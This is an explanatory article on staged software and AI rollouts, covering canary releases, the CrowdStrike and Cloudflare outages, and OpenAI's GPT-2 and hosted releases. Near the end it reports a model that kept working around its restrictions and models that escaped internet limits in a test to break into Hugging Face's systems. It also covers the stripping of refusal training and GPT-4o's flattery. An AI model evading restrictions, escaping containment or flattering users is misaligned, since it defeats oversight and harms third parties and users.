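# Staged rollouts of software and AI as a substitute for slow adoption

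## What slow adoption taught, and what a staged rollout is

A staged rollout, which some companies call a phased rollout, releases a product or change to a limited group of users first and then to more users in planned steps. Software makers rely on staged rollouts because a firm that runs a product on its own servers could otherwise change it for every user within minutes. Developers of artificial intelligence have adopted them for their models. Most older technologies spread slowly without anyone planning it. Makers had to build factories, find buyers and train mechanics, so diffusion (the spread of a technology through a population) took years or decades. This gave makers, users and regulators time to learn from a few early cases before most people encountered the technology. Engineers, AI developers and their critics disagree about how much of that learning a deliberate delay can restore.

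### Learning by using

Economists first measured this kind of learning in factories, where the cost per unit tends to fall as workers make more. Kenneth Arrow called the effect "learning by doing". In 1982 the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg added "learning by using", the gains users make as they understand a product better. His example was the jet engine, whose maintenance after a decade in use may cost only 30% of what it did at the start, according to *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995). A 2008 chapter by Nemet, quoted in Hudson's *Learning-by-using*, explains that in learning by doing the producer improves the good, while in learning by using the buyers get more out of it by changing how they operate it.

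Even a careful maker may not find every fault on the test bench before a product is used. Von Hippel and Tyre, two management researchers at MIT, studied two machines that a computer manufacturer had built for its own factories. One used a laser to check tiny dots of solder paste on circuit boards. The other was a robot arm with a camera that set components on those dots. Within about two years of the first installations, factory staff had met 27 problems that were serious enough to repair and whose cause someone had diagnosed. Twenty-two of them had surprised both users and developers.

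The robot arm, for instance, worked in the laboratory but sometimes failed in the factory. Its camera had to pick out metal patterns against the surface of the board, and it could not do this when the board was light yellow. The sample boards the factory had sent the developers happened to be green. Factory staff knew that the colours varied, but they did not know that the developers would be interested.

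In 15 of the 22 cases, the information that would have prevented the problem already existed while the developers were designing the machine, and in ten of those the developers had it. For example, they knew about the solder paste but used adhesive tape in its place in the laboratory, so they missed that components slid sideways off the firm mounds of paste. These problems came to light in use because a stopped machine is an obvious symptom, and somebody then traces its cause. The remaining seven problems came from changes that people made after installation. In one case, engineers thinned a plastic film on the boards to solve an unrelated problem, and the laser scanner began giving unreliable measurements because its light now passed through the film and bounced off the metal underneath. Von Hippel and Tyre think designers are very unlikely to foresee problems of this sort.

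Most of the clashes with the existing factory showed up within a month of installation, while the improvements that grew out of users' experience came later. The evidence covers only two machines in one company, and it counts only problems that reached the factory, so we can't tell from it what share of faults laboratory testing catches. In a later paper on factory equipment, *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, Tyre and von Hippel (1997) argue that different settings hold different clues to what is wrong, which suggests that ten users in one place may teach less than ten in different places.

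### Danish wind turbines, 1975 to 1981

Whole industries have gone through something similar. Bento and Wilson (2016) measured the formative phase of sixteen energy technologies, the early period in which makers try out designs before growth takes off, and found that it lasted 22 years on average. *Up-scaling, formative phases, and learning in the historical diffusion of energy technologies* reports that larger units came only after an often prolonged period of experiments with many smaller ones. The Danish wind turbine went through its early years faster than the 22-year average, and the people involved wrote down what broke.

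The modern Danish wind industry started with a carpenter, Christian Riisager, who connected a home-made turbine to the electricity grid in 1975 or 1976 (accounts differ on the year). Other self-builders followed, and they always had trouble with the blades. In 1977 Erik Grove-Nielsen set up a small workshop to sell ready-made blades, a story he tells in Winds of Change's *Økær Vind Energi 1977*. In May 1978 he delivered the first set of a new 5-metre blade, which had no air brakes, and four more customers soon had theirs.

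On 2 September 1978, the rotor of a turbine at Herborg spun out of control and all three blades flew off. Thirteen days later the same thing happened at Stoholm in a storm. The mechanical brakes failed, and the machine house fell off the tower while the owner was standing inside the tower. Two of the first five customers had now lost their turbines, and Grove-Nielsen stopped production.

Grove-Nielsen first thought of using brake parachutes. A customer talked him out of it, saying that owners annoyed by parachutes popping out would cut the wires. The customer pointed him instead to an old turbine at Gedser, which had run from 1957 to 1967 with blade tips that turned to act as brakes. Grove-Nielsen got the patent drawings and replaced the hydraulics with springs, so that the tips would work without a control system that a self-builder could get wrong. When the rotor spins too fast, centrifugal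 force throws the tip outward and a grooved shaft turns it across the direction of motion. The first set went to Herborg on 13 November 1978. A few days later the owner deliberately disabled the generator and the mechanical brake in a fresh wind, and the tips stopped the runaway.

The industry was still very small at that point, so there was little to correct. Denmark had 24 working turbines in 1979, three-quarters of them Riisager's, according to *An overview of the history of wind turbine development* (Gipe and Möllerström, 2022). According to *Wind Power*, Danish firms put more than 4,600 turbines into California alone during the 1980s, and Denmark itself had 3,230 by 1991. Gipe and Möllerström suggest that the fail-safe tips may have been the most important technical factor in the success of the Danish designs.

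In March 1980 Grove-Nielsen delivered the first set of longer, 7.5-metre blades to Vestas, then a maker of farm equipment, although no test rig for blades of that size existed. In December, after he had delivered 20 sets, one of the blades buckled in a storm at Hinnerup. He and a blacksmith built a rig in less than a week and broke a blade on it, which exposed the weak spot in the design. The redesign took about three months, with help from Vestas and from Risø, the Danish national laboratory, and Vestas had to change the blades on every turbine of that size it had sold. Even after this failure, in February 1981 a competitor, Nordtank, was in such a hurry for its first large turbine that it persuaded Grove-Nielsen to hand over a strengthened set that nobody had load-tested.

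Slowness alone does not explain what the Danes learned. Gipe and Möllerström note that the designer of the Gedser turbine knew in the 1950s that such rotors needed a separate brake, but the enthusiasts of the 1970s overlooked this and had to relearn it from the crashes of 1978. In Pennsylvania, Terry Mehrkam built turbines with the same defect, kept his design after serious runaways, and died trying to stop a runaway turbine. Germany's giant Growian turbine was about as limited a release as possible, a single machine, but it ran for only 420 hours before its owners dismantled it. The Danes could learn from a few early cases because the turbines were cheap enough to lose and because the man who made the blades heard about each failure within days and could act on it.

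### Five lessons

The learning that slow adoption made possible falls under five heads.

- Finding faults. The runaways and the yellow boards belong here: the product does not work as its maker intended, and somebody notices.
- Noticing delayed harm. Some damage needs time. In November 1981 a blade on that same Hinnerup turbine failed again, this time from fatigue, and a blade on the big turbine that the Tvind school had built in 1978 lasted 15 years before it failed. Other effects need numbers. Karnøe (2012), in *How disruptive is wind power?*, explains that the grid must match supply to demand at every moment, which a few turbines hardly disturb and a large share of wind power does. Danish utilities did not fear wind turbines in the early 1980s, when there were so few. The share of wind rose from 2% to 15% of Danish electricity between 1990 and 2000.
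- Building users' skill. Airlines learned to maintain their jet engines for less. The operators of the robot arm found an obscure command, several layers down in a menu, that did a daily chore far faster than the method its designers had in mind.
- Adapting institutions. When Riisager connected his turbine, the rules for power generation covered only central power plants. The association of Danish utilities responded, Karnøe writes, with guidelines that gave turbines a right to connect and their owners a modest price for the electricity. After the Hinnerup failure Risø's test station banned the type of power regulation that had strained the blade.
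- Passing lessons between makers. Tvind let others copy its blades. A Danish magazine, *Naturlig Energi*, printed the monthly output of nearly every turbine in the country, with the owners' reasons for any downtime underneath, and Winds of Change recalls that buyers used the figures to check the manufacturers' brochures.

These lessons take different amounts of time to learn. A fault can appear in an afternoon, but rules for connecting to a grid have to be worked out in meetings, and fatigue can't be rushed.

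### Ways of slowing exposure on purpose

A company can slow exposure by limiting the fraction of users, the time, the place or the capability, or by combining these limits. The common names for these methods overlap somewhat.

Software rollouts are usually staged by the fraction of users. In a canary release, engineers deploy a change to a small part of the system for a limited time and compare it with the rest, which serves as the control group, before deploying it more widely. A mail provider might run a new spam filter on one server in a hundred for a few hours. If the new version does worse, the engineers perform a rollback, which returns everyone to the old one. An A/B test randomly splits users between two versions to compare the results, as when a shop shows half its visitors a shorter checkout page. Strictly speaking, an A/B test is part of a staged rollout only if the winning version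 then spreads to more users. Canary releases and A/B tests often depend on feature flags, which are switches on the provider's side that turn a function on or off for chosen users without a new release.

Other methods lengthen the time before everybody has access. With a waitlist, people sign up and the company lets them in by batches, as Microsoft did with the chatbot in its Bing search engine. In a limited preview, the company picks the outside users, as OpenAI did when it first offered its language model GPT-3 to selected developers. Both end with general availability, when any customer who meets the ordinary terms can use the product. OpenAI had earlier published GPT-2 in successively larger versions over several months. AI developers now call the wider practice of releasing successive systems in steps, and learning from each, iterative deployment.

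A regional launch limits where a product is available. Google opened its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain before other countries, and also used a waitlist to limit access there.

When a company instead holds back a capability, the whole public may get the product on the first day without that function. GPT-4 could interpret images when OpenAI launched it, but the public could at first only type to it. If the function is dangerous as well as unfinished, a company may run a trusted access programme, which gives it only to vetted users.

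Danish wind power was slow in all four ways. There were two dozen turbines, years passed between one size and the next, the early failures all happened in one small country, and the machines were weak. The largest commercial model in 1981 had a capacity of 55 kW, according to UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development organisation, compared with 450 kW for turbines installed in 1992. A canary release, which may last an hour, mainly limits the fraction of users who get the new version at first.

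### The question in dispute

How much of what slow adoption taught can planned steps recover? There are three main answers.

One view is that a staged rollout recovers most of what slow adoption taught. Grove-Nielsen learned about runaway turbines from two wrecks and a telephone call, while a modern provider has measurements from every server, a control group, and the ability to undo a release in minutes. On this view, a small, closely watched group teaches the maker more per user than the first farmers with turbines did, and the maker can fix the problems it finds before most users get the release.

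Others hold that staged rollouts cannot replace slow adoption. They would point to fatigue, the grid, and the seven factory problems that arose only after people had changed the way they worked. A limited stage that lasts days or weeks ends before such problems appear, however carefully the company watches, and it leaves regulators and users little time to adjust.

The third answer is that wide release teaches more than either. Its supporters distrust the small group because whoever chooses it also unintentionally chooses the conditions in which the product is tested. If faults come from the variety of real use, the quickest way to find them is to let in as many different users as possible, and a long limited stage mostly postpones the learning. That argument is stronger when a fault is minor, such as a chatbot's silly answer, than when it is dangerous, such as a rotor throwing its blades.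 Much of the disagreement is over which of these a new AI system's faults would resemble.

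## The software engineers' case for trying a change on a few users first

The engineers who run large online services have made the most detailed case for staged rollouts. They start from what von Hippel and Tyre found in the factory, that some faults appear only in use. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, explains that test machines never quite match the real ones and that tests leave out some of what real users do. In Google's experience, most incidents begin when someone sends out a new program or a new configuration (the settings that control how a program behaves). If a company sends such a change to every machine at once, any fault in it reaches every machine too.

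### How a canary release works

The name comes from coal mining. Miners took canaries underground because gas overcame the birds before it overcame people.

Engineers install the new version on a few machines, called the canary, and send them a small share of real traffic. Over the same period, they compare the canary with a control group running the old version, using measures such as how many requests fail and how long each response takes. If the canary does much worse, they pause the release or roll it back. If the two groups do about equally well, they widen the release and compare again. According to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a new server program might go to a few machines in one data centre, then to all the machines there, and then to every machine in the world. Teams that use feature flags usually try a feature on 1% to 10% of users before they switch it on for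 everybody.

Engineers use a control group because a service's performance changes from hour to hour for reasons unrelated to the release. Suppose a company replaces the old version everywhere on a Monday and compares Monday's errors with Sunday's. People may use the service differently at weekends, so the company can't tell whether the new version or the change in usage caused any difference. If the company instead runs both versions on Monday, each for a different group of users, both groups get Monday's traffic, so the day of the week can't explain a difference between them.

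Even then, the machines may differ, because servers that have been running for days have stored recent answers and so respond faster than servers that have just started. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley therefore advise engineers to start an equal number of new machines running the old version alongside the canary, give them the same traffic, and compare the two.

Google's engineers also try changes on simulated users, which may spare real ones some harm, but this artificial traffic poorly reproduces the history that real users bring with them. It can also be dangerous, because fake orders sent to a live billing system might charge real credit cards.

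A few launches can't go out in stages. Google once helped to run a website that tracked Father Christmas around the world, and its audience all arrived on the same night. On Christmas Eve 2011, the site pushed traffic to Google's satellite-image service to 25 times its normal peak. The engineers had prepared switches, which they named the "Make-children-cry switches", to turn off parts of the site if the servers became overloaded.

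### The error budget

Users in the canary group encounter a change's faults first, which protects everybody else. Engineers track these failures with an error budget. The team first sets a target for the share of requests that should succeed. Google's engineers think the target should never be 100%, because every new feature and repair carries some risk. The error budget is the gap between the target and 100%, so a target of 99.9% allows one request in a thousand to fail.

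In Google's example, a new release fails 20% of the requests it handles. If it handles only 5% of the traffic, the failures across the whole service come to 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%. The damage shrinks in proportion to the share of traffic. A service with a target of 99.9% successful requests over thirty days has an error budget of 0.1% of its requests. If traffic is steady, releasing the new version to everybody uses up that budget 200 times too fast, and it is gone in 3.6 hours. Releasing it to 5% of traffic makes the budget last three days.

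A very small canary can run all the time. A service that answers 99.95% of requests successfully against a target of 99.9% has 0.05% to spare, so it could send that share of its traffic to untried versions and still meet the target even if all of those requests failed.

Google's engineers admit that the model is crude. It assumes that they notice and undo a fault about as quickly with a canary as without one. This may be optimistic, because a small group produces fewer failures, and an error rate of 1% across the service can go unnoticed among the ordinary errors. The fault is obvious only if the monitoring system reports the two versions separately. The model also counts only failed requests, so it leaves out incidents such as a data leak, which a rollback cannot undo.

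### How big, how long, and what to measure

A larger or longer canary gives clearer results, but a larger one exposes more users to any faults and a longer one delays the release. The right size depends partly on how varied users' requests are. A little traffic is enough if the requests are similar, but if they vary widely, the canary needs enough traffic to include the unusual ones. A failure that affects one user in a million may never appear in the canary. The time of day matters too, because some faults appear only under heavy load, and a canary run at three in the morning won't reveal them.

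Teams also have to decide what to measure. Failed requests and slow answers are good signs of trouble because users feel them directly. Processor load is a worse sign because it can rise without affecting users. Each measure needs its own acceptable limit. If the limits are too strict, the team keeps stopping good releases and people eventually ignore the warnings, but if they are too loose, bad releases get through. Google recommends a few well-chosen measures, perhaps no more than a dozen.

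The measure has to fit the length of the canary. If a team judges a half-hour canary by the number of errors in the past hour, the count could include errors from an unrelated problem that ended before the canary began, and the team might blame the new version for them. With slow jobs such as video encoding, the canary must last at least as long as one job, or the team will stop watching before the new version has finished a job.

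A team can get around these conflicts by using several stages. At first, when it knows nothing about the release, it keeps the canary small and looks only for obvious problems such as crashes. If the release passes, the team enlarges the canary and checks subtler measures that need more data.

Google strongly advises teams to run one canary at a time. Running two at once would save time, but each can distort the other's results. If errors rise, either change could be the cause. Both may also rely on the same database, so a change that slows the database makes the other canary look bad too. A canary and its control group can also affect each other. A person's first request may go to the new version and the next to the old one, and a wrong answer to the first can make the second go wrong.

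This rule limits how long a team can watch each release. A team that releases every day can't run week-long canaries, and one that releases twenty times a day has at most 72 minutes for each canary, even if it works around the clock. There is also a safety argument for frequent releases, since each one contains fewer changes and is easier to undo. But they leave less time for a slow problem to appear before the next version arrives.

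### Automatic verdicts

Google makes too many changes for people to compare the canary and control machines for each one. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system that automates this comparison, which at the time evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The tool that installs a change sets up the canary and sends the service a list of the canary and control machines and the period to compare. The service fetches the measurements, runs statistical tests on each pair and returns "pass" or "fail". If any check fails, the release fails. The installing tool then continues the rollout, rolls back the change or alerts a person.

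The service checks only whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control group, so if the old version is already bad, an equally bad new version passes. The service needs at least five minutes of data. Other tools take longer. Davidovich and Chamley ask for at least 50 data points for each measure, so an analysis with several runs can take hours.

Few engineers know enough statistics to choose the limits themselves, so the service works out from earlier releases how much each measure normally varies. If a check fails in most of a program's releases, the service treats the failure as normal for that program and ignores it. Davidovič and Beyer warn that an engineer who keeps retrying a harmful release will eventually get it through, because the service comes to treat the harmful behaviour as normal. The service also rejects some good releases. A new version that takes twice as long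 to answer but gives much better answers fails in one location after another, because the service measures the delay but not the improvement.

Some engineers overrode the verdict and released broken software. The developers blamed much of this on mistrust of complicated automation, so they added plain explanations of why a release had failed.

### Ramping up an A/B test

A/B tests need planned steps too, because a company should give a version that might be harmful to few people, but needs equal groups to measure a small effect well. If N people take part, a share p of them get the new version, and individual results have a variance of σ², then the variance of the measured difference between the groups is σ²/(N × p × (1 − p)), which is smallest when p is one half. With 5% of people on the new version, the company needs about 5.3 times as many participants as with an even split to measure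 the difference equally well.

A sensible schedule therefore starts with a few per cent of users, since releasing a change to half of them immediately could harm many people. As soon as the company has ruled out serious harm, it moves straight to an even split, because increasing the share by a few points at a time would protect users but delay learning the change's effect. The company learns most about the effect at this stage, so it keeps the even split long enough to include both weekdays and weekends. If the result is good, it releases the change to everyone else, in steps if the servers might not cope with the extra load.

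In *SQR*, Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) believe they were the first to study this balance of speed, quality and risk extensively. They offer principles for experimenters and a statistical procedure for deciding whether to widen a release. An algorithm recommends the next step from the results so far, and their software can widen the release automatically. This removes the temptation to widen it out of impatience, but the algorithm accounts only for harms that the experiment measures.

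### What canaries catch

Engineers are convinced that canary releases work, but there are few measurements of how well. Davidovich and Chamley report that Waze, the navigation app owned by Google, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice. They do not explain how Waze reached the figure. Davidovich worked at Waze and Chamley at Google, which helped to build the release tool that their article recommends.

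Davidovič and Beyer write that Google's service has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough to need a written investigation, and that teams that don't use it have noticeably more of them. The two groups of teams may differ in other ways, though, since teams that adopt a safety tool early are perhaps more careful in general.

The developers knew that their evidence was weak. They considered a proper experiment, deliberately ignoring a sample of failed verdicts and counting the outages that followed. They decided against it because so many other things affect the size of an outage that the result would have been unclear. Instead they read Google's reports on its large outages and looked for ones the service could have stopped but didn't. This review showed them which features to add, but it cannot be used to estimate the share of faults a canary catches.

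### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

Some of the best evidence comes from failures in which a company used staged rollouts for one kind of change and skipped them for another. CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside the Windows operating system on its customers' computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating it. New versions of the program go to CrowdStrike's own staff, then early adopters, then all customers, who can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, the company also sent out small files that told the program which new patterns of attack to look for, and it did not release these in stages.

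At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out such a file, and Windows computers that received it crashed. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, which protected computers that had not yet fetched it but did not repair the ones that had crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows machines to come back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

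The cause was that one type of pattern was defined with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed because every test, and every file of this type that CrowdStrike had sent out before, accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never needed the missing value. One of the two patterns added in July was the first to require a specific value there. The program tried to read a value past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

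The faulty code had itself gone through a staged rollout before reaching all customers in February 2024, and four patterns of this type then worked without trouble in March and April. No limited group could have found the fault until something triggered it, however long CrowdStrike had waited. Sending the July file to a few machines first would very probably have exposed the fault, because the crash came soon after the file arrived and was obvious. CrowdStrike reached the same conclusion and now tries each new pattern on a canary group, then sends it to successively wider groups, pausing at each step to collect measurements. Customers can also choose when and where they receive the files.

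### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

Sixteen months later, Cloudflare made much the same mistake twice. Its network sits between many websites and their visitors, filtering out attacks and speeding up delivery. Cloudflare (2025) explained on the day of the first outage that one of its programs produces a new list every few minutes of traits that help distinguish bots from people. The list goes to every machine immediately because bot makers change their methods quickly.

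On 18 November, engineers were changing permissions in the database that the program uses, one part of the database at a time. In the parts they had changed, the program's query returned duplicate entries, which lengthened the list. The software that reads the list had room for 200 traits, over three times as many as it normally used, and it failed when the list exceeded that limit. Visitors to the websites of Cloudflare's customers got error pages.

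In this case the gradual change made the problem harder to understand. The program produced a good list when its query reached an unchanged part of the database and a bad list when it reached a changed one, so the whole network kept failing and recovering every few minutes, and the engineers suspected an attack. An automatic test detected the trouble at 11:31 UTC, within three minutes of the first errors, but the engineers did not stop the distribution of new lists until 14:24. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

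The next outage came on 5 December. Security researchers had just disclosed a serious weakness in React, a widely used tool for building websites, and Cloudflare wanted its filter to inspect larger requests so that it could block attacks. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers began to roll this change out in stages, then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off through a separate system that changes settings on every server within seconds. This triggered a programming error that had been in an older part of the software for years. Websites that accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for about 25 minutes. After the November outage, the company had planned to give such changes the same protection as new software, but it had not finished the work.

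Even the staged change had a flaw, though a much milder one. Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) records that the company later returned its paying customers to the smaller limit because the filter was blocking too many harmless requests. Customers on the free plan had seen no increase in wrongly blocked requests and kept the larger limit. This is awkward because Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes starting software rollouts with the company's own employees and then its free customers, whose websites would not have revealed this fault.

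Cloudflare published its repair plan, *Code Orange*, on 19 December. In it, the company admitted that a new version of its software had to pass several checks before it reached the whole world, while a new setting reached 90% of its servers within seconds. It promised to put settings through the same checks by the end of March 2026. On 20 February 2026, before that work was finished, another faulty change withdrew the routes by which traffic reached some customers who bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, cutting them off from the internet (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). Cyber Security News traced the fault to an automated clean-up task that was part of the repair programme.

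In spring 2026 Cloudflare declared the work complete. A new system called Snapstone bundles changes to settings, releases them step by step and undoes them automatically if the measurements get worse. A machine that receives a list it cannot read now keeps using the previous one. Cloudflare says the November fault would today affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. It also says its internal settings no longer reach the whole network instantly "in most cases", so some may still do so.

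Outsiders can check this only roughly. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) lists the major cloud outages of 2026 up to mid-November and includes only one at Cloudflare, on 20 February. IBTimes Australia's *Cloudflare Down* (2026) cites a monitoring service that counted 76 smaller faults in thirty days, although Cloudflare denied any significant disruption when users complained on 3 September. A few months without a global failure is consistent with the repair having worked, but Cloudflare had also gone six years without one before November 2025.

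### What the outages say about the method

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both knew how to run staged rollouts, but each exempted one channel because attackers move fast and a gradual release leaves some customers unprotected until it finishes. Cloudflare has since concluded that near-instant changes are rarely necessary. In most cases, trying the change on a small group for a few minutes would have been enough, because the faults of July 2024 and of both Cloudflare outages in 2025 showed within minutes as crashes or failed requests, which any monitoring system can count. The engineers' case is strong for faults like these, and the largest failures came through the channels that bypassed staged rollout.

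Famous outages are a biased sample, however, because only fast, measurable failures get called outages. A change that slowly gives users a bad habit does not raise the error rate, so the canary passes and nobody writes an incident report. OpenAI's 2025 update to its GPT-4o model passed its A/B tests, and users then found that the model flattered them absurdly. An error budget would not have registered the problem, because every request had succeeded.

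## The AI developers' case for releasing in steps

AI developers can't rely on error counts alone, and they can't predict everything people will ask of a program that accepts any request in ordinary language. Many of them argue for iterative deployment because they expect to learn from each released system how to build and protect the next one. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made versions of this argument since 2019.

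### Learning from each system before the next

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, applied the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes it hard to plan without experience. He argued that a company should therefore put weaker systems into real use first, so that it has more than one chance to get a powerful one right. He also wanted a gradual transition so that people could discover the benefits and drawbacks for themselves and governments could write rules while little was at stake.

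In iterative deployment, each step can be a whole system more capable than the last, and the company may release it to everybody at once, whereas a canary release starts with a small share of users. The early systems reveal problems before the company releases more capable ones. There is no control group, and the public's protection comes from the early systems' limited capabilities, even if millions of people use them. The lessons from one system are useful only if the next resembles it closely enough.

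OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, defends that assumption. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems instead of the sudden jump to AGI it once imagined, so it thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. If a jump were coming, developers could only rehearse for it, and they would have to treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities deserve. OpenAI notes that people in the field who expected a jump tended to see the launch of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn.

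OpenAI allows for exceptions. Its 2025 statement describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If the risks become unacceptable, the company may restrict a system to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed but not the AI itself. Altman had also written that OpenAI would change its plans significantly if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, but he did not say how anyone would know when that had happened.

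Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of OpenAI's main competitors, base their rules on a model's dangerous capabilities instead. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set thresholds for these capabilities, and a model that reaches one needs stronger security and tighter release controls, as Toh and Jain (2026) explain in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is similar. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that such policies commonly specify when developers must test a model, for example during training, before deployment and afterwards. A company could follow rules like these without believing that release is the best way to learn.

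### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI first released a model in steps in 2019, although it had not announced a staged release at the start. In February it described GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It published only a small version because it worried about malicious uses, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought this a smart precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. In May the company stopped refusing to publish the full model and adopted what it called a "staged release".

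The February version had 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, on 5 November. Anyone could download each version once it was out, so the stages limited the model's ability rather than the number of users.

Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the full model with four research partners. Cornell University studied how easily generated text fools people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested how well software could detect its writing. In August, OpenAI said that the partners' findings, or misuse of the version it had just released, could still change its plan to publish the full model.

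The Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI became more inclined to release the full model because the last doubling in size had made the text only slightly more convincing. The Middlebury team, however, showed that GPT-2 could produce white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist propaganda after further training on texts from each ideology.

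Detection also remained unsolved. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but it had estimated in August that a usable one would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If the detector also misjudged 5% of human writing, it would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human-written articles. OpenAI published it anyway to help researchers, while admitting that it would also help people trying to evade detection.

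Most of these lessons came from researchers who set out to study the model, and OpenAI could have commissioned their work without publishing anything. The public stages mainly added the finding that there was "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This finding is weak because people ran their copies on their own computers, where OpenAI could not see them. The company acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

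The delay also could not stop others from building similar models. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Other organisations had released larger models by November. OpenAI kept to its schedule so that the field would have one complete staged release to study.

In 2025 an OpenAI statement cited the company's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 as an example of the outsized caution that comes from believing AI advances in sudden jumps. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way", Fortune (2025) reported. According to The Decoder, he argued that the gradual release was already iterative deployment and that many safety experts had welcomed it given what people knew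 at the time. The record supports him on the first point, since OpenAI released one version, watched how people used it and consulted its partners before deciding about the next.

The disagreement matters in practice because a limited stage that ends without trouble nearly always looks unnecessary afterwards. A developer that sees each uneventful stage as wasted caution will find reasons to shorten the next one.

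### From published weights to hosted access

In June 2020 OpenAI began keeping GPT-3 and later models on its own computers. It gave selected developers and researchers access through an API, which lets other people's programs send requests to a model and receive its answers. Outsiders could now use a model without having its weights, the learned numbers needed to run it.

Toby Shevlane called this approach "structured access". The developer lets people use a model through an interface it controls, so it can enforce rules, monitor use and withdraw access. Irene Solaiman described release as a gradient from fully closed models, through staged release, hosted services and APIs, to downloadable weights and full openness. In Toh and Jain's summary of her argument, each position trades some control for some openness.

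A company that hosts a model can limit how much each person uses it, investigate abuse, cut off abusers, repair the safeguards or shut the model down. It can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When a 2025 update made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights, and people download them more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Even if OpenAI removed the file, existing copies would still work.

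Safeguards are also less reliable once people can run a model themselves. Many are separate filters that check requests and answers, and a person who runs the model at home can switch them off. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but in an experiment that Toh and Jain cite, researchers undid that training in a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 with less than $200 worth of computing. People have also removed such training from a hosted model by using an interface that let customers train it further, but in that case the provider can notice and revoke access.

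Published weights can't be rolled back. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, and after each release it could only decide whether to publish the next size. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers who intend to publish weights should first offer partial access, watch for unexpected uses, and revise their plans before publishing.

Hosting, however, limits what outsiders can learn about a model, because they see only the answers to their own requests, while the company sees every request. Casper and colleagues point out that when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, independent researchers could do safety research on a model close to the best available.

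OpenAI reported after two years of hosted access that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. The misuse it saw often took different forms from those it had feared most, and it was building new tests to fill gaps it had found in the existing ones. These findings are what one would expect if laboratories cannot foresee how people will use their models. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and outsiders have no access to the records behind its conclusions.

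### Employees as an early stage

OpenAI's most detailed evidence comes from use by its own staff. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's tests, which suited models that worked for shorter periods, had missed this behaviour.

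Because only a limited group was using the model, under monitoring, OpenAI noticed the problem and withdrew access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long jobs, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When it replayed a small set of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

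OpenAI gave no figures for the replay and graded the failures itself, but the case shows each step of the method working: a small group, a fault, a pause, a repair and a second trial. It gives less support to the claim that each system prepares its makers for the next. OpenAI's experience with earlier models had not prepared it for this one's persistence, which it discovered by watching a small group use the new model. That is closer to a canary release.

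In the same month OpenAI disclosed a failure that a careful release could not have prevented. During an internal test of cybersecurity skills, several of its models escaped the restrictions on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already argued that a capable model can do harm during training or internal use, and that a test just before public release comes too late to catch this.

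### The three stages of November 2026

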